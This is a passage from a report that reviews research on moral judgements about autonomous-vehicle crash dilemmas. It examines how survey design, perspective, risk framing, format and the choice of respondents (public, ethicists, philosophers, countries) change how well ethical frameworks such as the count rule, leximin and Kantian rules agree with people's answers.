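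Allen and his colleagues also pointed out that a machine might be recognisable because it behaves better than people do. They therefore suggested a comparative version, in which judges read descriptions of what a person and a machine did and say which acted less morally. The machine passes if judges don't choose it more often than the person. That standard may be too low, since people often behave badly. A car that matched an average driver's conduct could still do things nobody would defend.

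In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 299 US adults moral evaluations written by people and by the language model GPT-4. Participants who did not know the source rated GPT-4's reasoning more highly than the people's, but when asked, they identified the source more often than chance. GPT-4 thus passed a version of the comparative test but failed the original one, possibly because its answers seemed too good.

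A system can also reach verdicts similar to people's while responding to different features of a case. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, report that people and language models tended to reject utilitarian choices in complex dilemmas, but the models were more sensitive to personal framing.

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm used the moral Turing test to discuss machine morality in *Issues in robot ethics* (2015), but Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz rejected it in *Against the Moral Turing Test* (2016). They argued that a test based on imitation rewards deception, lets poor reasoning pass, and may accept worse conduct than the machine is capable of. They proposed that designers should instead aim for *verification*, by building systems whose reasoning can be inspected and reliably indicates how they will act.

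GenEth comes closer to meeting this demand than a system trained only to imitate answers, because an engineer can work out beforehand what its principle implies for a child in the road. The engineer still needs a reason to call that result a mistake. Almost anyone would give the same reason in the child's case, but people disagree about using the bystander's body in Case D. There, the engineer could learn from the principle what the car will do, but not whether the car should do it.

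## Designing the dilemmas and the questions

The human answers used to score a framework come from a survey or experiment. Its designer decides which features of a crash vary, which answers people may give, whose position they imagine themselves in and how certain the deaths are. Many of these decisions affect people's answers, so they can raise or lower a framework's agreement rate even though the framework stays the same.

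### Forced choice in the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million of their decisions, from 233 countries and territories. Visitors see 13 crashes per session, and for each one they click on the outcome they prefer, either the one where the car stays on course or the one where it swerves. This is a *forced choice*, because visitors cannot answer that the two outcomes are equally acceptable.

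Software generates the crashes by varying nine features: humans or pets, staying or swerving, passengers or pedestrians, more or fewer lives, men or women, young or elderly people, legal or illegal crossing, fit or less fit people, and higher or lower social status. A dozen such features can be combined into millions of crashes, too many for a conventional survey. Awad and colleagues therefore used *conjoint analysis*, which estimates how much each feature contributes to people's choices when several features vary at once. For age, the estimate is

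P(spared | young) − P(spared | elderly),

averaged over the other features of the crash. It came to 0.49. If a young group is on one side and an elderly group on the other, sparing either means hitting the other, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Visitors therefore spared the young in roughly 75% of such choices.

Very different populations could produce that figure. Three-quarters of visitors might always save the young while the rest always save the elderly, or half might always save the young while the other half pick at random. A framework that always protects the young would get the same score from both populations, although only the first includes people who consistently disagree with it.

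Visitors' strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. They had a moderate preference for sparing people crossing legally. They also favoured women, fit people and people of higher status, but less strongly, and had only a weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course. These results appear to support the count rule and weaken the case for the course-keeping rule.

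To score a framework, however, a researcher needs people's answers to the individual cases, because an average effect may not show how people judge a particular crash. In the 16 dilemmas on which Awad, Anderson and colleagues trained their program, the majority always put legality before an extra life. Across the whole survey, the number of lives mattered more than legality. One likely reason is that the average for number includes crashes with up to four additional lives on one side, while the 16 dilemmas never had more than one.

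The nine features also limit which theories the survey can test. None of them records whether the car uses somebody's body to stop, so even 40 million decisions cannot show whether people distinguish Case D from Case A. The outcomes are deaths, not risks of death, so leximin and the count rule give the same verdicts about the number of deaths.

Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their estimates were for the nine features, and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries, the Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Pakistan, and the Southern one consists of Latin American countries and some with French influence. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern, so a framework that ignores age would probably agree better with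 Eastern respondents. People from individualistic cultures more strongly preferred saving the larger number, which would raise the count rule's score among them.

### Allowing equal treatment

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that the Moral Machine found preferences for some people over others because its visitors could not express a preference for equality. They randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to one of two sets of questions about how cars should be programmed. One set required people to choose, for example, whether cars should kill men to save women or the reverse. The other set also let them answer that cars should treat the lives of both groups equally. Of the people who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

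Most people who want equal treatment evidently use a tie-breaker when they have to choose, so their answers to a forced choice do not cancel out as random picks would. If 97.9% of people had picked at random and everyone else had saved women, only about 51% of the answers would have favoured women, but the actual share was higher.

"Treat equally" may also have appealed to people because it doesn't mention killing. In a second study, Bigman and Gray therefore changed the third answer to say that cars should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but for lawfulness, 53.1% preferred to spare people who obey the law. In a third study, 89.9% preferred a car that considers only features of the situation, such as the number of people, to one that also considers age, gender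 and status.

In a reply printed with Bigman and Gray's comment, the Moral Machine researchers restated that policymakers would benefit from knowing what citizens prefer in critical situations. Forced-choice questions are useful here because "treat them equally" doesn't specify what a car should do. A car that ignores gender still has to hit someone, and it could either stay in its lane or choose at random.

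The studies also differed in how general their questions were. Bigman and Gray asked about gender by itself, as a matter of general programming, and in their forced choice the gap between saving women and saving men was about 75 percentage points. The Moral Machine's gap for gender was smaller than its gap for age, which was 49 points and one of its strongest effects. Someone with a slight preference for saving women can express it when asked a general question about gender, but may ignore it in a pictured crash that also involves children or a red light.

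Adding the "treat equally" answer greatly changes the score of any framework that ignores gender, including the count rule, leximin and all the Kantian encodings discussed above. When nothing else separates the two sides, such a framework matches 50% of the forced answers on average if it picks a side at random, but 97.9% of the answers if "treat equally" is available and it picks that.

The same wording would work badly for Case A, where the groups differ in size. A supporter of the count rule treats lives equally by counting each one once, and someone who would toss a coin to decide between saving two people and saving one also claims to treat lives equally. Both could tick the same box while disagreeing about what the car should do. "Either option is acceptable" would be clearer.

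### Whose position respondents imagine, and how long they have

Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan found in a 2016 paper that people approve of utilitarian cars but want to own ones that protect their passengers. Participants in six online studies approved of utilitarian cars, according to the abstract reprinted in Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) add in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* that people wanted protection for their families as well as themselves. In Case B, the count rule could therefore agree with most people about what cars should do but disagree with them about which car to buy.

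Frank and colleagues examined perspective and time pressure in seven studies. In the first six, participants saw one crash and clicked on the outcome they thought a car's programming should produce. They imagined being the pedestrian, the passenger or an onlooker. In the first four studies, they also had either five or thirty seconds to answer. The table gives the share who chose to hit the pedestrian in the second and third studies, in which the car was heading for a barrier that would kill everyone inside.

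| Imagined position | One passenger, 5 seconds | One passenger, 30 seconds | Two passengers, 5 seconds | Two passengers, 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 17.0% | 24.2% | 4.3% | 60.0% |
| Passenger | 22.0% | 41.3% | 28.8% | 50.0% |
| Onlooker | 22.4% | 29.1% | 26.4% | 42.2% |

With two passengers, the count rule requires the car to hit the pedestrian, so its agreement rate in the same crash ranges from 4.3% to 60.0% depending only on the instructions. The extremes are probably partly noise, since 286 people were divided among six groups, and it would be strange if people who imagined being the pedestrian were really the most willing to have the car hit them.

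Frank and colleagues may also have exaggerated the effect of time by excluding some slow and fast answers. The survey software could not enforce the limits, so they excluded people in the five-second group who took more than seven seconds and people in the thirty-second group who took less. This kept quick deciders in one group and removed them from the other, so some of the difference between the groups may come from the kinds of people left in each. In the seventh study, 128 participants in a Danish laboratory made 84 decisions each, the software enforced the limits, and the analysis excluded nobody. As onlookers, they chose to hit the pedestrians in 38.8% of decisions under time pressure and 49.6% with more time, which is better evidence of a real but moderate effect. With more time, they chose this in 43.1% of decisions when they imagined being a pedestrian and 57.9% when they imagined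 being a passenger.

Changing the car's original path had little effect on participants' choices but would greatly change how often the course-keeping rule agrees with them. The car was heading for the pedestrian in the first study and for the barrier in the second, and in both only about a quarter of participants chose to hit the pedestrian. The rule requires the car to stay on its original path, so its agreement rate would rise from about 25% in the first study to about 75% in the second.

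Labels cause a related problem. Frank and colleagues call it deontological to spare the pedestrian. In their first study, sparing the pedestrian meant leaving the lane, which Mbrice and colleagues would have scored as the wrong answer for a Kantian car. A reader who compared the two papers by their labels would wrongly think they measured the same thing.

Small details of a picture can also affect participants' answers. In the fifth study, participants who imagined being the passenger were more willing to hit the pedestrian when the passenger sat in the back seat (44.9%) than in the front (18.4%), even though nobody was driving. Frank and colleagues think people held a passenger in the "driver's" seat partly responsible.

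In the sixth study, participants were less willing to hit a pedestrian who crossed at a red light than one on an ordinary crossing. Some may have thought the red light was for the car, so the researchers redrew the picture for the Danish study, with red lights for the pedestrian and a green one for the car. The effect reversed. Crossing on red multiplied the odds of being hit by 3.63, which would turn a 30% chance into about 61%. Anyone who used the earlier picture for Case E could have concluded that people don't care about fault.

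### Certain death or a risk of injury

Most crash dilemmas treat death as certain, but a real car would have to act on estimates of risk. For the four experiments in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) told participants how likely each side was to suffer serious injury or death. Each participant programmed their own car to hit either a wall, endangering themselves, or five pedestrians. Participants believed that three other people were programming cars at the same time, but a computer script supplied the others' decisions.

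In the first experiment, the driver and the pedestrians always faced the same risk, which varied from 10% to 90%. The count rule and leximin both require choosing the wall at every level, because it puts one person at that risk instead of five. But participants chose the wall less often as the risk rose, so both rules would match their choices more often at 10% than at 90%. In the second experiment, the two risks varied separately. When the driver's risk was low, participants tended to choose the wall. When the driver's risk was higher, the pedestrians' risk influenced the decision more.

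The third experiment comes closer to separating the two rules. For several levels of risk to the driver, 111 participants chose whether the car should always hit the wall, always hit the pedestrians, or hit the wall only if the pedestrians' risk exceeded a threshold they set with a slider. If the driver's risk is *d*, the count rule (applied here to expected injuries) switches to the wall when the risk to each pedestrian exceeds *d*/5, which is 18% for a driver facing a 90% risk. Leximin switches only when the pedestrians' risk reaches the driver's own. The average threshold rose with the driver's risk but stayed below it, so participants accepted the greater danger to themselves at a lower pedestrian risk than leximin requires.

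The average may not be a rule that anybody followed. De Melo and colleagues recorded "always the wall" as a threshold of 0 and "always the pedestrians" as 100. If 60 people gave the first answer and 40 the second, the average would be 40, a threshold that none of them chose. The individual answers would be more informative for a comparison with the frameworks.

A similar slider would work well for Case C. The lone pedestrian's chance of survival if the car stays would remain 10%, and respondents would say how high each of the other five people's chance of survival must be before the car should swerve and endanger them. Under leximin, the car swerves as soon as that chance is above 10%. Under the count rule, it swerves only above 82%, because at 82% the five face 5 × 0.18 = 0.9 expected deaths, the same as if it stays. A threshold of 50% would show that the respondent followed neither rule,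 which a single question about 10% and 11% could not reveal.

In the fourth experiment, de Melo and colleagues told participants what people had supposedly chosen in earlier studies and showed them matching decisions by the other drivers. Participants chose the wall more often when others seemed to do so. If researchers show respondents the results so far, the answers will therefore depend partly on those results.

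### Judging a driver or a vehicle

A framework gives the same verdict for a human driver and an autonomous vehicle unless someone encodes a difference between them. *Humans, machines, and double standards?* (2023) tested whether people also judge the two alike. In two experiments, participants rated what a human driver or an autonomous vehicle had already done, from 1 ("very reprehensible") to 6 ("very justifiable"). The vehicle had either hit an obstacle, killing the person inside, or killed one, two or five pedestrians.

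In the first experiment, 360 participants gave the human driver an average of 3.64 and the vehicle 3.18. They also seemed to think especially well of a driver who gave up his own life, but this effect was small and disappeared in the second experiment, which had 755 participants. The general preference for the human driver remained (3.39 compared with 2.86). Giving the vehicle the name Alina and describing its driving system as intelligent raised its average to 3.11.

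People ranked the two actions in the same order for drivers and vehicles. In both experiments, participants rated sacrificing the person inside more highly than sacrificing the pedestrians, and the difference grew with the number of pedestrians. A researcher who only wants to know which outcome people prefer in Case B can therefore ask about either the driver or the vehicle.

The choice matters more if the researcher uses the ratings to decide what people find permissible. In the two-pedestrian version of the second experiment, sacrificing the passenger scored 3.94 for the human driver and 3.43 for the vehicle, while sacrificing the pedestrians scored 2.81 and 2.25. If every average above the midpoint of 3.5 counted as "permissible", the driver would have one permissible option and the vehicle would have none. The count rule, which requires sacrificing the passenger, would then match the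 verdict on the driver but conflict with the one on the vehicle.

*How should autonomous vehicles behave in moral dilemmas?* compares judgements of human drivers with judgements of how vehicles are programmed. A company chooses the programming in advance, with time to think, and applies it to thousands of cars. People could reasonably hold it to a stricter standard than a driver's half-second reaction, so the question should make clear whether it is about a single crash or a policy.

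### Text, pictures and virtual reality

Clicking on a picture is different from steering a car into someone, so researchers at Osnabrück University in Germany tried to make the choice more realistic with virtual reality. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, analysed the decisions of 189 participants. Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, report the same number of participants and matching results, so the two papers almost certainly describe one experiment and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

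Participants wore a headset and travelled along a road at 36 kilometres an hour. People appeared out of a fog in both lanes, and the participant had four seconds to decide whether to change lanes. The screen went black just before the collision. When one lane held a single adult and the other held two, four or six, participants hit the single person in 95.4% of trials. The car started in either lane at random, so a rule of always staying in the starting lane would have matched only about half of these choices.

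In the version closest to Case A, the car was heading for two adults and could avoid them only by driving onto the pavement and hitting one. About 85% of participants drove onto the pavement, and about 92% did when the car was heading for three or more people. When participants could save others only by driving into a chasm, as in Case B, they did so in 52% of trials to save two people and in roughly 70% to save five or more. Bergmann and colleagues found that 39% of participants always sacrificed themselves and 20% never did. Another 17% sacrificed themselves only once the group was large enough, and the rest followed no clear pattern.

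Faulhaber and colleagues conclude that people's choices were largely utilitarian. This fits the trials that varied only the number of people, but Bergmann and colleagues point out that saving the larger group is also consistent with deontology when the car must hit somebody. Leximin also requires saving the larger group. About 90% of participants saved a child instead of an adult, which the count rule cannot explain because one person dies either way, though a rule that counted remaining years of life could. Bergmann and colleagues also acknowledge that having so many trials about group size may have led participants to think the researchers wanted them to compare numbers.

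Participants may not have expected the outcomes the researchers intended. After the experiment, some said the car was too slow to kill anyone. A participant who expected two pedestrians to survive a collision, but expected to die in the chasm himself, would have been following the count rule when he hit them, but the researchers would have recorded a failure to minimise deaths. Asking participants at the end what they thought would happen could identify such cases.

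*How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019), by another team from Osnabrück, compared virtual reality with text. The study showed 85 participants the same kinds of dilemma as realistic road scenes and as words on a grey background. Half the participants wore headsets and had about four seconds to decide, while the others used an ordinary screen without a time limit. A second study, with 93 participants and entirely in virtual reality, compared response times of about four seconds with times of 1.2 to 1.6 seconds.

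The method made little difference to the main results. Across conditions, participants saved children in about 90% of cases, elderly people in about 10% and women in about 60%. However, participants in the second study valued elderly people more highly in the realistic scenes than in the text. Participants in the first study also preferred to stay in the lane, but this preference was much weaker than the effects of age and gender, and the evidence for it in the second study was inconclusive.

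Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that the different methods measure very similar things. But their participants chose between two figures that differed in age, gender or species, and the studies didn't include groups of different sizes, self-sacrifice or the use of somebody's body. Sütfeld and colleagues also mention earlier research that found large differences between virtual reality and text in dilemmas designed to set deontology against utilitarianism. Their conclusion may therefore not extend to Cases A, B and D, where the frameworks disagree most.

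### Choosing, permitting and blaming

Most of these experiments asked people to choose an outcome. This suits the count rule and leximin, which pick one option except in a tie. But Bergmann and colleagues observe that most ethical theories only define what is allowed or forbidden and leave the agent to find the right action within those limits. To test such a theory, a researcher should ask separately whether the car may stay and whether it may swerve. This allows four patterns of answer, including one where neither option is permissible. Only separate questions can test the version of the humanity formula that forbids both staying and swerving in Case A.

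As in Case A, the score in Case D depends on whether respondents are asked what they would choose or what is permissible. Of the 100 invented respondents to Case D, 45 chose to stay. Suppose 30 of them think swerving is wrong because it uses the bystander's body, while the other 15 prefer staying but think both options are permissible. Suppose also that all 55 who chose to swerve think swerving is permissible. Reading 1 of the humanity formula permits staying and forbids swerving, so it matches 45% of respondents' choices but only 30% of their judgements about whether swerving is permissible. The 30% figure is the better test of Kant's idea, because someone can prefer staying without thinking that swerving is wrong.

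Rating scales better suit a framework based on Ross, in which one duty can outweigh another by a little or a lot. If people rate swerving 4.5 and staying 4.3 in one case, and 5.5 and 1.5 in another, a forced choice might produce the same majority in both, but the ratings would show that the first conflict was much closer. Researchers still have to decide which ratings count as permission, and the midpoint of the scale is an arbitrary dividing line.

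Blame is a judgement about the agent, and it depends on what the agent knew, intended and could have avoided. Someone may blame a driver for looking at his phone before the crash and still think he swerved in the right direction. None of the encodings described so far takes the agent's negligence as an input, so blame ratings are a poor test of their verdicts. Such ratings would be better suited to testing a theory of responsibility or of an agent's moral worth.

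Judgements of permissibility can also differ from judgements of blame. *Humans, machines, and double standards?* describes a 2015 study by Bertram Malle and colleagues, in which people thought it more permissible for a robot than for a human to sacrifice one person to save four, and a 2019 study by Young and Monroe, in which people blamed autonomous vehicles more harshly than human drivers. The studies used different dilemmas, so they don't contradict each other. But a manufacturer relying on only one could badly misjudge the public's reaction to a crash.

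### A checklist for the five cases

Before collecting answers about a crash dilemma, a researcher should be able to say yes to each of these questions:

1. Has the researcher derived every framework's verdict for every version of the case?
2. Can respondents say that both options, or neither, are permissible?
3. Do they know whose position to imagine and whether they are judging a driver, a vehicle or a rule for all vehicles?
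4. Do they know how likely each person is to die, and do they believe it?
5. Does a second version change the feature of interest and as little else as possible?
6. Has a small trial shown that people understand the picture or text as intended?

The table applies the checklist to the invented cases.

| Case | Main question | Version to compare it with | What the comparison could show |
|---|---|---|---|
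| A | May the car stay? May it swerve? Which should it do? | The car is heading for the one pedestrian, and the two are in the other lane | Whether people follow the number of deaths or the lane |
| B | Which should the car do, from the position of an onlooker? | The same question from the position of the passenger or a pedestrian | How far self-protection affects the answer |
| C | How high must the five people's chance of survival be before the car should swerve? | The lone pedestrian's chance if the car stays is 40% instead of 10% | Whether the threshold moves as leximin or the count rule predicts |
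| D | May the car swerve? | Case A, in the same words except for the bystander's position | Whether using a person's body matters |
| E | Which should the car do, or is either acceptable? | The pedestrian in the lane is crossing on green | Whether people hold the pedestrian's fault against him |

Case D needs a written description as well as a picture, because from above it looks almost the same as Case A. Respondents should first answer a factual question, such as whether the two pedestrians would survive if the bystander were not there. Anyone who says yes has misunderstood the case, so their moral judgement is not evidence about the use of a body.

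In Case C, when the lone pedestrian's chance of survival rises from 10% to 40%, leximin's threshold also rises to 40%. The count rule's threshold rises from 82% to 88%, because staying now causes only 0.6 expected deaths. A respondent who answers 50% both times is following neither rule, but might be applying another simple one, such as that nobody should face worse than even odds.

Respondents in Case A should see both the original and the reversed version in random order, or different people should see each. In the reversed version, the count rule, leximin and the course-keeping rule all require the car to stay, so high agreement there cannot favour one over another. The evidence comes from people who change their answer between versions. Someone who swerves in the original and stays in the reversed version is following the number of deaths. Someone who stays in both may be keeping to the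 lane or refusing to endanger a person who was safe.

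## Choosing whose judgements to use

An agreement rate compares a framework with particular people, so a researcher can change it by asking different people. Suppose that 80 of 100 members of the public choose to swerve in Case A, as before, and that 12 of 20 ethicists do. The count rule then matches 80% of the public and 60% of the ethicists. If the researcher pools all 120 answers, it matches 77%. If 100 ethicists had answered in the same proportions, the pooled figure would have been 70%, even though the rate within each group would have stayed the same.

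The right reference group depends on what the comparison is for. Researchers testing a framework built on Ross's theory need respondents who have considered the case carefully, whether or not they are philosophers, because Ross took such people's convictions as his data. A government that wants to know if its citizens will accept a rule for cars needs a representative sample of them. To check whether a program applies Kant's theory correctly, a researcher should ask Kant scholars to examine its derivations. The Ethical Turing Test used five ethicists, a very small group for any of these purposes.

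### Judging the driver, the driving and the outcome

Most of the experiments described so far presented fatal crashes to people with no special training. A team led from North Carolina State University has instead asked philosophers, ethicists and students about everyday driving. According to the team's *Agent-Deed-Consequence model*, people judge conduct by the person's character and intentions (the agent), whether the act follows the rules (the deed) and what results from it (the consequence). The team links the agent to virtue ethics, the deed to deontology (the family of duty-based theories that includes Kant's and Ross's) and the consequence to consequentialism. Each of the three features can be good or bad, so each driving story has eight versions.

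Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) wrote two stories for *Morality on the road*. In one, a caring or abusive parent is late driving a child to school, and either stops at a yellow light or speeds up to beat the red. The child then arrives on time or misses school because of a minor accident. In the other, a man who is kind or hostile to a stray dog drives his mother's cat to the vet. He obeys the traffic rules or ignores a stop sign, and arrives safely or causes an accident. Participants read one version of each story and rated from 1 to 10 how morally acceptable the driver's conduct was to them and to society. The researchers averaged the two ratings.

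The participants were philosophers with at least a master's degree. Of the 306 who finished, Pflanzer and colleagues removed 32 who had given the same answer throughout a set of questions, which left 274. All three features affected the ratings. Keeping the traffic rules had the largest effect (2.73 points), and a good outcome added 1.08 points. Keeping the rules raised the average rating more when the driver was a good person (from 4.6 to 7.8) than when the driver was a bad one (from 2.9 to 4.7). But the statistical model explained very little of the variation in ratings of the cat story, so the evidence comes mainly from the school run.

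Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues reported two further studies in *Goodness behind a wheel* (September 2026). For Study 1, they invited nearly 4,000 scholars who had submitted work to a bioethics journal, and recruited 796. They excluded 208 people who had completed less than 67% of at least one measure, 96 whose answers hardly varied and 35 whom the survey software flagged as possible bots. This left 457 ethicists, 57% of those recruited. Each ethicist judged one version of each story, slightly adapted from the earlier study; 231 read the stories as text and 226 watched them as computer-generated video clips.

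Study 2 began with 206 students who had no formal background in moral philosophy. The researchers excluded 34 for incomplete answers and 26 for answers that hardly varied. The remaining 146 watched 15 clips each, drawn from five stories, on a screen that surrounded them. The table shows how many points higher participants rated the good version of each feature than the bad one. The numbers in brackets are the size of Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference by the typical spread of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

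| Feature | Ethicists, text | Ethicists, video | All ethicists | Students, surrounding screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's character | +1.06 (0.50) | +3.72 (1.88) | +2.39 (1.21) | +3.27 (1.16) |
| Rule-keeping | −1.37 (0.69) | +1.66 (0.84) | +0.14 (0.07) | +0.88 (0.31) |
| Outcome | +1.97 (0.99) | +0.13 (0.07) | +1.05 (0.53) | +0.73 (0.26) |

The two differences with a *d* of 0.07 were not statistically significant. The students' figures are for personal acceptability, and their ratings of acceptability to society showed a similar pattern.

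The ethicists who watched videos answered more like the students than like the ethicists who read text. In both video groups, character mattered most and rule-keeping came second. The format may have affected the answers more than expertise did, although the two studies differed in other ways. A researcher who compared ethicists reading text with laypeople watching videos could easily mistake an effect of format for an effect of expertise.

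The ethicists who read text found it more acceptable to break the traffic rules than to keep them, whereas the philosophers in the 2025 study strongly preferred keeping them after reading almost the same text. A framework that always requires obeying traffic rules would agree with one group of experts and disagree with the other. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that the ethicists may have regarded the violations as minor breaches of convention, but say they have no compelling explanation. A mistake in labelling the conditions could also produce this reversal, so somebody should reanalyse the data before treating it as a real difference between the groups.

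The effect of character is also hard to interpret. Participants were told to consider all the circumstances when rating "what the man did in the situation", and in some versions the driver was abusing a child. Some may therefore have given low ratings mainly because of the abuse, not the driving. Cecchini and colleagues accept that such strong portrayals may have exaggerated the effect. All the drivers were human, and none of the crash frameworks discussed so far takes a driver's character as an input. The researchers suggest that an autonomous vehicle could show something like good character by braking gently and being courteous at junctions, but this wouldn't help it choose between two groups of pedestrians.

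### Whether ethicists of different schools converge

Both papers use the *Preference for Precepts Implied in Moral Theories* scale to measure participants' theoretical leanings. Participants rate, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agree that various things matter when they judge a situation. Four items concern people's intentions, aims, motives and interests, and count towards virtue ethics. Four concern obligations, rules, norms and duties, and count towards deontology. The last three concern happiness, pleasure and whether someone ends up better or worse off, and count towards consequentialism.

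Cecchini and colleagues assigned each ethicist to the theory with the highest standardised score if it was at least 0.3 above the next highest. This produced 149 deontologists, 146 virtue ethicists and 142 consequentialists, and left 20 people unassigned. They found no significant evidence that deontologists gave more weight to rule-keeping, virtue ethicists to character or consequentialists to outcomes. They concluded that ethicists tend to agree about low-stakes traffic situations even when they favour different theories. An earlier study by Pflanzer and colleagues also found no significant differences of this kind. In its press release, AlphaGalileo's *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions*, co-author Veljko Dubljević says that philosophers of every school "all reached the same conclusions".

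That claim is too strong, because a study can miss a difference that exists. The 2025 study had only 37 deontologists, fewer than five for each version of the school story. The way it sorted people into groups is also doubtful. Its 159 "virtue ethicists" scored higher on the deontology items than the deontologists (5.47 vs. 5.15) and higher on the consequentialist items than the utilitarians (5.93 vs. 5.53). Many of them may have agreed with most of the statements. The 2026 paper used a better sorting method, but the assumption that the items measure three separate theories fitted its data poorly.

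The strongest evidence of convergence comes from the students. A Bayesian comparison favoured, by about 63 to 1, a model in which students' theoretical leaning made no difference to how they responded to the different versions. But students with different leanings gave significantly different ratings on average. They seemed to agree about which conduct was better but not about how acceptable it was.

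In Study 2, students classed as deontologists gave the rule-keeping versions personal ratings 0.39 points lower than the rule-breaking ones, a surprising result that may be a by-product of the study's design. The researchers had left out the versions in which everything was good or everything was bad. In the six that remained, two of the three rule-keepers were bad people, compared with one of the three rule-breakers. Since character was worth 3.27 points, a simple comparison of averages would lower the rule-keeping versions' relative score by about 1.1 points, more than the 0.88 that rule-keeping was worth.

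The scale is also a poor guide to the theories in this report. Kant cared a great deal about motives, so a Kantian might well be classed as a virtue ethicist. No item mentions what people could agree to or reasonably reject, so a contractualist's most distinctive belief doesn't affect the score. Even perfect convergence among the three groups wouldn't show that followers of Kant, Scanlon and Ross agree.

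### Philosophers on fatal dilemmas

Philosophers disagree about dilemmas in which lives are at stake. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the results of the 2020 PhilPapers Survey. Of the 7,685 academic philosophers invited, 1,785 completed it. In the standard trolley case, 63.4% accepted or leaned towards switching and 13.3% towards not switching. In the footbridge case, 22.0% favoured pushing the man and 56.0% opposed it.

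The rest gave other answers. For the trolley case, PhilPapers lists 7.7% as undecided, 6.2% as saying that there is no fact of the matter and 5.1% as finding the question too unclear. Some wrote in that switching was permissible, which was not covered by the options "switch" and "don't switch". The count rule's agreement rate depends heavily on whether a researcher includes these people, as the table shows.

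| Philosophers counted | Count rule matches in the trolley case | Count rule matches in the footbridge case |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who answered the question | 63.4% | 22.0% |
| Those who favoured one of the two options | 82.7% | 28.2% |
| Specialists in normative ethics who did so | 87.8% | 24.2% |
| Other philosophers who did so | 82.1% | 29.4% |

Using specialists' judgements instead of other philosophers' changes the rates by only five or six percentage points. Leaving out everyone who rejected the two options raises the rate in the trolley case by 19 percentage points.

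Philosophers' theories also helped to predict their answers. Accepting consequentialism correlated with being willing to push the man (*r* = 0.42), which is moderately strong for a survey of this kind. This is a reason to doubt that the convergence in everyday traffic would carry over to crashes, though not a conclusive one, because the two lines of research differ in more than the stakes. The PhilPapers Survey asked philosophers directly which theory they accepted, and the footbridge case, unlike the school run, was designed to set the theories against each other.

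In earlier work on the Agent-Deed-Consequence model, *Deciphering moral intuition*, Dubljević, Sattler and Racine (2018) found that people's ethical leanings did affect how they weighed the features in stories outside traffic, according to Cecchini and colleagues. Pflanzer and colleagues add that the features had different effects when the stakes were high. Cecchini and colleagues leave open whether the convergence extends to high-stakes cases. If it does, it is more likely to appear in Case A than in Case D, because philosophers divide more evenly when saving people requires using somebody's body.

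### Whether experts judge more steadily

One reason to prefer experts would be that irrelevant details influence them less, but Bourget and Chalmers found that one such detail, the order of the questions, had a strong effect on philosophers. Among those who would not push the man off the footbridge, 83.6% of those who saw the trolley case first said they would switch the trolley, compared with 67.1% of those who saw the footbridge case first. Almost everyone who would push the man would also switch the trolley, whatever the order.

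This agrees with earlier experiments by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, which Bourget and Chalmers cite. In 2012, Schwitzgebel and Cushman reported that order influenced professional philosophers about as much as it influenced academics in other subjects. Their 2015 follow-up reached the conclusion in its title, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*. Trolley cases may be especially sensitive to order, since Bourget and Chalmers found no significant order effects in nine other pairs of related questions after correcting for the number of comparisons.

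A defender of expert judgement could say that the philosophers were learning from the first case. Someone who has just refused to push a man to his death may notice a principle against killing and then apply it to the switch. This would explain why the effect appeared only among those who refused to push. But philosophers who had already settled on that principle through years of study would have applied it to the switch without seeing the push case first.

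Among philosophers who took part in both the 2009 and 2020 surveys, the share who favoured switching fell from 74.8% to 67.4%. After adjusting for changes in the number of "other" answers, this was the group's largest shift on any question.

Philosophers' expertise is still useful for building a framework or checking its reasoning. A philosopher is more likely than most people to notice that a case description omits how a victim is used, or that a supposed derivation from Kant has a gap. But these skills don't justify treating philosophers' answers to trolley cases as a more stable standard than the public's.

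### One country or many

Awad and colleagues compared responses to three dilemmas across countries in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants* (2020). Max Planck Society's *Sacrifice one person in order to save five?* describes the dilemmas: the standard trolley case, the footbridge case and a version of Loop, which resembles Case D. In every country, people accepted the sacrifice most often in the standard case, less often in Loop and least often on the footbridge, but acceptance levels varied considerably between countries. People were less willing to sacrifice one person in societies where it is hard to leave old relationships and form new ones.

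Countries can share this ordering and still have opposite majorities on the same case. Suppose that 85% of people in one country accept the sacrifice in the standard case, 70% in Loop and 55% on the footbridge, while the figures in another are 65%, 45% and 25%. In Loop, the count rule agrees with most people in the first country and disagrees with most in the second. A researcher who tested Case D in only one of these countries could therefore be misled about what people in general think.

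Bence Bago and colleagues (2022) repeated earlier American experiments in 45 countries to find out why people reject some sacrifices. They varied whether the agent used physical force on the victim and whether the victim's death was a means of saving others or a side effect. People in all three of the Moral Machine's country clusters objected more to sacrifices that involved physical force. In the Western cluster, force also mattered more when the victim was used as a means, but the evidence for this effect was inconclusive in the Eastern and Southern clusters.

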